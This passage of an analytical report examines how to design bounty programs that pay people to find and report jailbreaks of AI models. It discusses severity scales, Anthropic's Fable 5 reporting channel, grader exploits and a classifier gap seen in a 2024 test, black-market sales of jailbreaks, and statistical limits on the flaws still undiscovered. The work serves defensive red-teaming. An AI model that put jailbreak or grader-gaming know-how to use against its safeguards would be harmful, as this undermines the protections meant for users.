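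CNAS proposed instead that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce and grade each jailbreak themselves. CNAS's scale, like Anthropic's, has four criteria, but one of them is depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task. This criterion would have recorded the UK institute's progress from single exchanges to agent tasks, which Anthropic's criteria do not measure directly. Anthropic's scale puts more emphasis on the skill an attacker needs.

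For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity, and to staff a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The draft does not set a payment for any severity level.

### An unpaid reporting channel

Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it restored the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as of August 2026. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can publish the jailbreak after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Finders can also report it to other developers whose models have the same weakness. The program pays nothing, whereas one of Anthropic's earlier classifier bounties paid up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.

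These terms suit finders who want credit or a fix and have no buyer, but they do little for someone with a lucrative alternative. Suppose a finder values the credit for a jailbreak at $15,000 and could sell it for $30,000. If acceptance is certain and reporting costs nothing, a $25,000 bounty that allowed publication would be worth $40,000 to the finder, who would report. If the only channel were unpaid, reporting would be worth $15,000, and the finder would sell unless legal or moral concerns outweighed the difference.

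As Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, Anthropic itself once warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market.

They attribute the channel's openness to pressure from the Fable 5 dispute, since Anthropic still requires an NDA for jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The timing supports this explanation, but another is possible. Defenders can use much of what a cyber jailbreak produces, whereas instructions for a biological weapon have little defensive use, so Anthropic has a stronger reason to keep reports of biological jailbreaks secret.

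As of early December 2026, Anthropic seems to have published no results from the channel and no later version of the severity scale. Without knowing how many submissions there were and how they were graded, outsiders can't tell whether openness has made up for the lack of payment.

### Claims about Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and limited the related Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The new version raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, although Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking. The extra false alarms from the June fix may therefore have been temporary.

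The safety claim also changed. Anthropic had announced that testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but for Fable 5.1 it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If "critical" has the same meaning as in the draft scale, the new claim doesn't cover jailbreaks at the next level down, "high". It could also be true even if someone had found a universal jailbreak, as long as that jailbreak was hard to use or offered only a modest gain in capability.

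Anthropic also left the UK AI Security Institute out of testing before releasing Fable 5.1, eWeek reported. The institute had made the most progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so its absence made the testing less likely to reveal a severe flaw.

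## Program designs tested against the evidence

Flaws go unreported to developers for different reasons, so a program design that brings in some of them may not bring in the rest. For example, a larger reward can persuade a finder to report a flaw instead of selling it, but it does little to motivate someone who expects triage to reject the report.

| Design | Missing flaws it could recover | Main evidence |
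|---|---|---|
| Steep rewards for rare, severe flaws | Flaws that finders sell, keep or don't look for | Google's findings before and after its 2024 raise |
| Payment for partial results | Incomplete jailbreaks that finders hold back | Payouts in an Anthropic bounty |
| Retainers and payment for effort | Flaws that experts don't look for because other work pays better | Interviews, and the response to a Google grant |
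| Loyalty pay | Flaws that regular finders might sell | Reasoning about incentives |
| Back payment when rewards rise | Flaws that finders save for a better price | Reasoning about incentives |
| Payment for duplicates | Flaws that finders don't write up because they expect to lose the race | Platform data and models |
| Open entry with a route into an invited tier | Flaws that only an unknown finder would spot | Platform data, contests and a small experiment |
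| Filters that judge reports | Good reports stuck behind bad ones | Models |
| Delayed publication rights | Flaws that finders publish at once because a program demands secrecy | Interviews |
| Independent adjudication | Good reports that triage rejects | Surveys and interviews |
| Third-party buyers | Flaws whose developer pays nothing or has lost finders' trust | Existing buyers and cost estimates |

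### Severe flaws and partial results

Rewards that rise steeply with severity have the strongest support. Google's 2024 reward increase brought in about ten times as many findings a month in the company's most sensitive products, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). Steep rewards also avoid most of the waste of a flat bounty, because people who report minor flaws don't receive the increase.

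Finders have more to lose from a disputed grade when the reward schedule is steeper. If a severe flaw earns $50,000 and the next level down earns $2,000, a 30 percent risk of a downgrade cuts the expected reward to $35,600. The developer also saves $48,000 by downgrading the flaw, which gives finders a reason to distrust its decision. Ordinary bounties also can't match a broker who offers millions for a phone exploit.

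A developer can also reward jailbreaks that partly succeed, as Anthropic did in its 2024 test, for which it invited 405 of 800 applicants. The reward rose with the number of forbidden questions that a jailbreak got the model to answer, up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the company still paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys. The total was about $20 an hour for an estimated 4,720 hours of testing.

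Anthropic received 113reports. Some questions were much harder to protect than others, with over 30 successful reports for the question that was easiest to jailbreak and four for the hardest. One person also found a mistake in Anthropic's deployment of its classifier that let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged an answer. If Anthropic had paid only for universal jailbreaks, most of these people would have had little reason to submit a report.

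Partial rewards also encourage participants to target the grader. Anthropic concluded that the highest-scoring reports mainly exploited its grading rather than its safeguards. It also paid the full reward for answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give, so participants had no financial reason to get more detail. Anthropic acknowledged that better incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

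A finder may still hold back a partial jailbreak while trying to complete it, for fear that the developer will block the method. To address this, the developer could pay $5,000 for the partial result immediately, leave the method unblocked for two weeks, and pay the other $45,000 of a $50,000 reward if the finder completes the jailbreak in that time. This leaves a known weakness open, so it is safest on a test system that the public can't use.

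### Paying for time and loyalty

A prize alone rarely covers an expert's time. The specialist team in *Render Before Reading* charged roughly $139 an hour, so 200 hours of work would cost $27,800. If those hours have a 10 percent chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the prize would have to be $278,000 to cover that cost on average.

A developer can instead pay the $27,800 as a retainer, a fixed fee for a set amount of work. This costs the same on average as the $278,000 prize, but the expert no longer risks earning nothing. That risk keeps some finders from hunting full time, and the response to Google's December 2024 grant suggests that skilled people accept other forms of payment.

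A retainer appeals as much to someone with a 1 percent chance of success as to someone with a better chance. A prize discourages the weaker candidate, who knows the odds are poor. Paying partly by retainer and partly by result keeps some of that deterrent. Paying by the hour also requires a reliable count of hours. Anthropic estimated testing time by counting the blocks of time in which each person used the system, then adjusted the total using participants' own reports. Someone paid on that basis could inflate their hours by leaving a script running.

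A retainer gets an expert to search, but it doesn't make reporting a flaw more attractive than selling it. Loyalty pay helps a little because a finder who sells may lose it. If a finder expects $60,000 in future loyalty bonuses and sees a 30 percent chance that the developer would discover a sale, the risk of losing the bonuses reduces the value of selling by $18,000. That could change a close decision, but not one involving a $1 million offer. Newcomers also earn less for the same flaw under loyalty bonuses such as OpenAI's.

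Back payment gives finders less reason to hold a report until the reward rises. If the developer promises to pay the difference on any report from the previous year, finders lose nothing by reporting now. But a developer that had paid $25,000 each for ten reports would owe another $250,000 when it doubled the reward, so it might raise rewards less often. OpenAI limits this cost with a 30-day cutoff.

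### Duplicates and open entry

Paying for duplicate reports makes a finder's reward depend less on being first. If a finder has a 40 percent chance of being first to report a $50,000 flaw, the report is worth $20,000 on average. Paying later reporters a quarter of the reward raises this to $27,500.

If a program pays for duplicate reports, a finder can have a friend submit the same flaw. A developer could divide one fixed reward equally among everyone who reports the flaw before the fix. A finder would then gain nothing from an accomplice if nobody else had reported the flaw. But if one rival had also reported it, the finder and accomplice would together get two-thirds of the reward, instead of the half the finder would get alone. Equal shares also remove much of the reason to report quickly.

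Zhou and Hui find that a developer benefits from processing duplicates more efficiently, as long as the technology isn't too expensive. They cite software that uses a report's text and other details to recognise duplicates with up to 98 percent accuracy. Duplicate jailbreaks may be harder to recognise this way, because two very different prompts can exploit the same weakness.

Open entry addresses a different problem, that the developer doesn't know whom to invite. Maillart and colleagues found that no single person discovers most of the flaws in a program. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) describes an experiment in which 30 people reviewed a small web application containing seven known flaws. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95 percent of the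 time.

A developer that wants this variety without a permanently open submission queue can set a public challenge on a harmless target and invite the people who solve it into the program. A biology program would still need to vet them.

A bug bounty program should not reward newcomers for holding back their best flaw until they have entered its invited tier, as GitHub's can. If GitHub paid the higher invited-tier rate for a critical flaw that earns its finder entry, newcomers would have no reason to report minor flaws first.

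### Filtering reports instead of people

Open entry brings in more bad reports. A program can respond by restricting who takes part or, as Oyama and colleagues prefer, by filtering the reports. Since July 2023, Sherlock, a platform for cryptocurrency software, has withheld payment from participants whose overall record falls below a set standard.

In Laszka and colleagues' model, finders divide their time between searching for flaws and checking whether their discoveries are real. An invalid report costs the developer time but costs the finder nothing. Without a rule against them, finders therefore skip the checking and submit everything. The paper compares three rules:

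- An accuracy threshold admits only people whose reports are valid often enough.
- A rate limit caps the number of reports each person can submit.
- A validation reward pays a bounty for each valid report and deducts a fixed sum for each invalid one.

The deduction gives finders a reason to check their discoveries before reporting them. If four out of five discoveries are false alarms and each invalid report costs the finder $50, checking first saves an average of $40 per discovery. A finder who can check a discovery in less than $40 worth of time will do so.

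| Rule | Developer's gain when all finders check equally well | Developer's gain when half check poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Validation reward | 69% | 52% |

The validation reward does best with a mixed crowd because it lets each finder decide how much checking is worthwhile. An accuracy threshold makes finders who are bad at checking spend a lot of time meeting the common standard. The rate limit is the riskiest rule, since a badly chosen cap can leave the developer worse off than with no rule.

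These gains come from a numerical example with invented values, in which one discovery in five is valid and a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing one. HackerOne's own figures provide some practical support for the accuracy and rate rules. The share of invalid reports fell from 54 percent to around 25 percent after it introduced them, but that comparison doesn't count any valid reports the rules kept away.

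The model is also of little use for studying adverse selection. Its finders differ in how well they check, but none has a rare skill or a buyer for a flaw. The model can, however, show how to stop bad reports from delaying good ones.

Deductions suit ordinary software flaws better than jailbreaks, because a jailbreak may work only some of the time. An honest finder could then fail the developer's check by chance and lose money. A developer could reduce this problem by allowing a second try, as Anthropic did for most of its 2024 test. It could also deduct money only for reports that describe something impossible.

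### Publication, appeals and outside buyers

Letting finders publish after a delay costs the developer no money, and in the earlier example it more than doubled the value of reporting for a finder who wanted publicity. A program could let finders publish 90 days after a report, or sooner if a fix is ready. For findings about biological weapons, it could let them publish the date and severity grade but never the method.

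Interviews with jailbreakers leave little doubt that some want an audience, but they don't show that people with the most dangerous methods would report them in exchange for the right to publish later. Someone who wants to warn the public immediately won't accept a delay. Publication can also help attackers if the fix is incomplete. Finders who fear a lawsuit may not use the right to publish, so it is worth little without a safe harbor.

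Independent adjudication lets a finder appeal to someone who doesn't work for the developer. If this raises the chance of acceptance for a valid $25,000 finding from 60 to 80 percent, it adds $5,000 to the expected payment, as much as raising the reward by a third would. Most of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees had disagreed with a program's decision, so there is probably demand for it.

An adjudicator may be independent only in name if the developer chooses and pays them. A platform could instead assign one at random from a panel, and the panel could also regrade a sample of rejected reports that nobody had appealed. Apart from fees, the main drawback is that more people see dangerous material.

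A third-party buyer helps when finders don't trust the developer or the developer offers no reward. Frei and Rochford propose a central buyer run by a government or an industry association. In 2020, 50 of about 2,900 software vendors accounted for 57 percent of published vulnerabilities. The other 43 percent were spread across companies that may never run a bounty. A central buyer could also pay once for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and warn all of them.

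Zhou and Hui argue for outside funding on economic grounds. In their model, a developer offers smaller bounties than would be best for society because it ignores some of the benefit of turning attackers into reporters. A public subsidy helps when the developer is bad at finding its own flaws, but it can backfire when the developer is good at finding them, by leading it to search less. The European Union has sponsored bounties for some open-source software since 2017.

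An outside buyer depends on the developer to fix the flaws, though, and until that happens the buyer holds working attacks that others would like to steal.

### Two pools of finders

Even with a well-designed program, the developer doesn't know how many flaws remain undiscovered. Capture-recapture, the animal-counting method described earlier, is one way to estimate that number.

Suppose one pool finds 12 flaws and another finds 15, with 6 in common. The second pool found half of the first pool's flaws. If it also found half of all flaws, its 15 findings imply a total of 30:

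12 × 15 / 6 = 30

Together the pools found 21 different flaws (12 + 15 − 6), so 9 remain unseen.

The Chapman estimate, which corrects the formula for small samples, gives (13 × 16)/7 − 1, or about 29 flaws in total, 8 of them unseen. The 95 percent interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from 21 flaws, meaning none remain unseen, to about 39.

According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used the method since Eick and colleagues treated the defects that each inspector found as one catch. Eick's group applied it to 13 review sessions but could not check the estimates because it did not know the true number of defects. The 2026 paper tests such estimates on a computer-checked proof and explains how false entries affect them. If one list is complete and a fifth of the entries on the other are false, the estimate is 25 percent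 too high.

For jailbreaks, the hardest part may be deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw. If staff recognise 4 matches instead of 6, the estimate rises to 45 flaws, 22 of them unseen. If they count 8 matches, it falls to between 22 and 23, with 3 or 4 unseen.

The estimate is also too low when some flaws are hard for everyone to find. For example, a product might have 15 easy flaws and 30 hard ones. Each pool has a 60 percent chance of finding any given easy flaw. For a hard flaw, the chance is 10 percent for the first pool and 20 percent for the second. On average, the pools will find 12 and 15 flaws, with 6 in common, as before. But the product has 45 flaws, so 24 are unseen instead of 9. The easy flaws produce most of the overlap, which makes both pools look more thorough than they are.

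Atefi and colleagues found that people rediscovered some types of flaws in Chromium and Firefox significantly more often than others. People also rediscovered severe flaws more often than less severe ones, perhaps because the bounties for them were larger.

Skilled finders who avoid both pools make the underestimate worse, because flaws that only they can find never affect the estimate. Adding a third pool of people like those in the first two wouldn't help. The estimate can also be too high if the pools specialise in different things, because they will share few findings even if together they have found nearly everything.

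Both pools need to test the same version of the product. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a company leaving the flaws found in a code review unfixed to see whether its testers find them again. The flaws stay open during the test, and the result is less useful if programmers are changing the code quickly.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates the chance that the next report describes a new flaw. The method needs only one list of reports, provided that it includes duplicates. It divides the number of flaws reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 100 reports include 12 such flaws, the chance is about 12 percent.

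They call this estimate an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common flaws, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29 percent and the true figure averaged 28 percent, yet the estimate reached the true figure in only 53 percent of runs. In a bounty, the estimate also predicts the next finder's report, not the next attacker's discovery. If finders don't submit unpaid duplicates, common flaws will look rare and the estimate will be too high.

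### No finds in 3,000 hours

When testers find nothing, there are no lists to compare, but the hours they spent still set a limit. Suppose they find universal jailbreaks independently at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is

*e*^(−3,000*r*)

The chance of a clean result is 5 percent when the true rate, *r*, is about 0.001, or one per 1,000 hours. The chance is lower at higher rates, so one per 1,000 hours is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence.

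Anthropic described its 2024 test as over 3,000 hours, but its average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The upper bound falls from about 0.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 hours as the estimated hours rise across that interval. Anthropic cautions that participants may have overstated their hours.

With a bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, an attacker with the same ability as the testers could still have up to an 18 percent chance of success in 200 hours. If an expert attacker gets as much done in one hour as a typical tester does in ten, the maximum rises to 86 percent. If testers report only a quarter of the universal jailbreaks they find, even an attacker with the same ability as the testers could have up to a 55 percent chance.

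Participants in the 2024 test received a description of the system and feedback on which answers had passed, which a real attacker would lack. But the prototype they attacked was too restrictive for practical use, refusing about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so the bound doesn't apply to a usable version.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that a tester who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every remaining question, while an attacker might get only a few answers before the developer blocks it. The paper suggests that the developer update its defences every 24 hours during a test, or sooner if a tester has already used a jailbreak as often as an attacker could in a day. If jailbreaks are too rare to test this, staff can make variations of one they already have and give them to several testers.

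### Planted flaws and expert teams

A developer can measure its testers' detection rate more directly by planting flaws. If testers find eight of ten planted flaws and 20 real ones, their detection rate is about 80 percent and the estimated total of real flaws is 25. With only ten planted flaws, however, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate runs from 44 to 97 percent, so the real total could be between about 21 and 45.

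Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, propose planting flaws for a different purpose, to attract finders. People may not search if they doubt there is anything to find, and a planted flaw guarantees that somebody can win. In the model, one planted flaw is enough, and the easier it is to find, the more searching the same prize money attracts. In an example with two finders and a small budget, adding a planted flaw raises the developer's net benefit by about a quarter. Adding one doesn't help if the budget is already large enough to attract the right amount of searching.

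Finders need to trust that the planted flaw exists, so the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the altered code before the contest and reveal the code afterwards. Gersbach and colleagues also suggest using planted flaws to estimate how many people are searching and to decide whose reports to read first.

A planted flaw should be easy to find if it is meant to attract testers, but as hard to find as the real flaws if it is meant to measure their ability. A developer that used easy flaws to measure ability would overestimate its testers. It is also difficult to plant a realistic flaw without already understanding the weaknesses the test is supposed to reveal.

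Planted flaws are a poor test of whether finders would report valuable flaws. A flaw planted in a test copy has no resale value, so finders have little reason to hide it. Planting a sellable flaw in the public product would test their honesty, but it would put users at risk.

A developer can also check a bounty's results by hiring an independent expert team. Suppose a bounty ends after 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, and the hired team then finds one in 20 hours. If the team were no better than the bounty's testers, the chance of this would be at most about 2 percent. The developer could conclude that the team had more skill or better access, or that someone in the bounty had kept a jailbreak secret. It should give both groups the same access to rule out that explanation. Paying the team a fixed fee also removes much of its reason to hold out for a better price, although its members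 could still sell what they find.

If the expert team finds nothing in 20 hours, the evidence is weak, because the upper bound is still 150 findings per 1,000 hours. The team's result is most useful when it contradicts the bounty's.

### An illustrative program for $500,000

The following program and its amounts are hypothetical. A developer has $500,000 a year to find jailbreaks that get its model to help with cyberattacks.

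| Use of the money | Budget | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks | $200,000 | Two rewards of $100,000 |
| Partial results | $70,000 | 14 rewards of $5,000, which count towards a later full reward |
| Duplicates | $20,000 | Two payments of $10,000 for independent reports within 14 days of the first |
| Retained experts | $112,000 | Four people for 200 hours each, at $140 an hour |
| Open qualifying round | $28,000 | 28 prizes of $1,000 on a harmless target, with an invitation for each winner |
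| Independent appeals | $30,000 | 20 cases at $1,500 |
| Planted weaknesses and analysis | $40,000 | Ten weaknesses in a test copy |

The experts and the qualifiers first spend two weeks testing the same unchanged copy, without seeing each other's reports, so that the developer can compare their findings. The developer then blocks methods as finders report them. Finders may publish after 90 days, and everyone who reports a universal jailbreak, including retained experts, can claim the full reward.

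A larger main reward costs more per report but persuades more finders to report. If a finder has an 80 percent chance of acceptance, values publication credit at $15,000 and spends $2,000 on reporting, a $100,000 reward makes reporting worth $93,000, while a $50,000 reward makes it worth $53,000. The higher reward would therefore win over finders whose outside options are worth between $53,000 and $93,000, but someone with a $200,000 offer would still sell.

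The $200,000 would pay for four rewards at the lower price but only two at the higher one. If finders report an average of two universal jailbreaks a year, the chance that the budget can't cover them all is 5 percent at the lower price and 32 percent at the higher one. The developer should promise to pay any extra winners from the next year's budget, because a finder who doubts that any money is left has a reason to go elsewhere.

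Retained experts cost more than a fifth of the budget and may find nothing. Without them, the program would rely on outsiders, and an outsider with a 10 percent chance of success in 200 hours would expect about $40 an hour from the main reward, far less than an expert could earn elsewhere. The qualifying round is a cheap way to look for talent, but some of the 28 winners may never return.

The two-week comparison leaves known weaknesses unblocked in the test copy. If the same weaknesses affect the public model, the developer has to choose between protecting users immediately and getting a clean comparison. It should protect users if a finding is severe, even if that spoils the estimate.

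The budget provides only limited assurance. If the experts find no universal jailbreak in their 800 hours, the upper bound on the discovery rate is about one per 267 hours, and an equally skilled attacker could have up to a 53 percent chance of finding one in 200 hours. Lowering the bound to one per 1,000 expert hours would take about 3,000 hours and cost $420,000, leaving only $80,000 for everything else.
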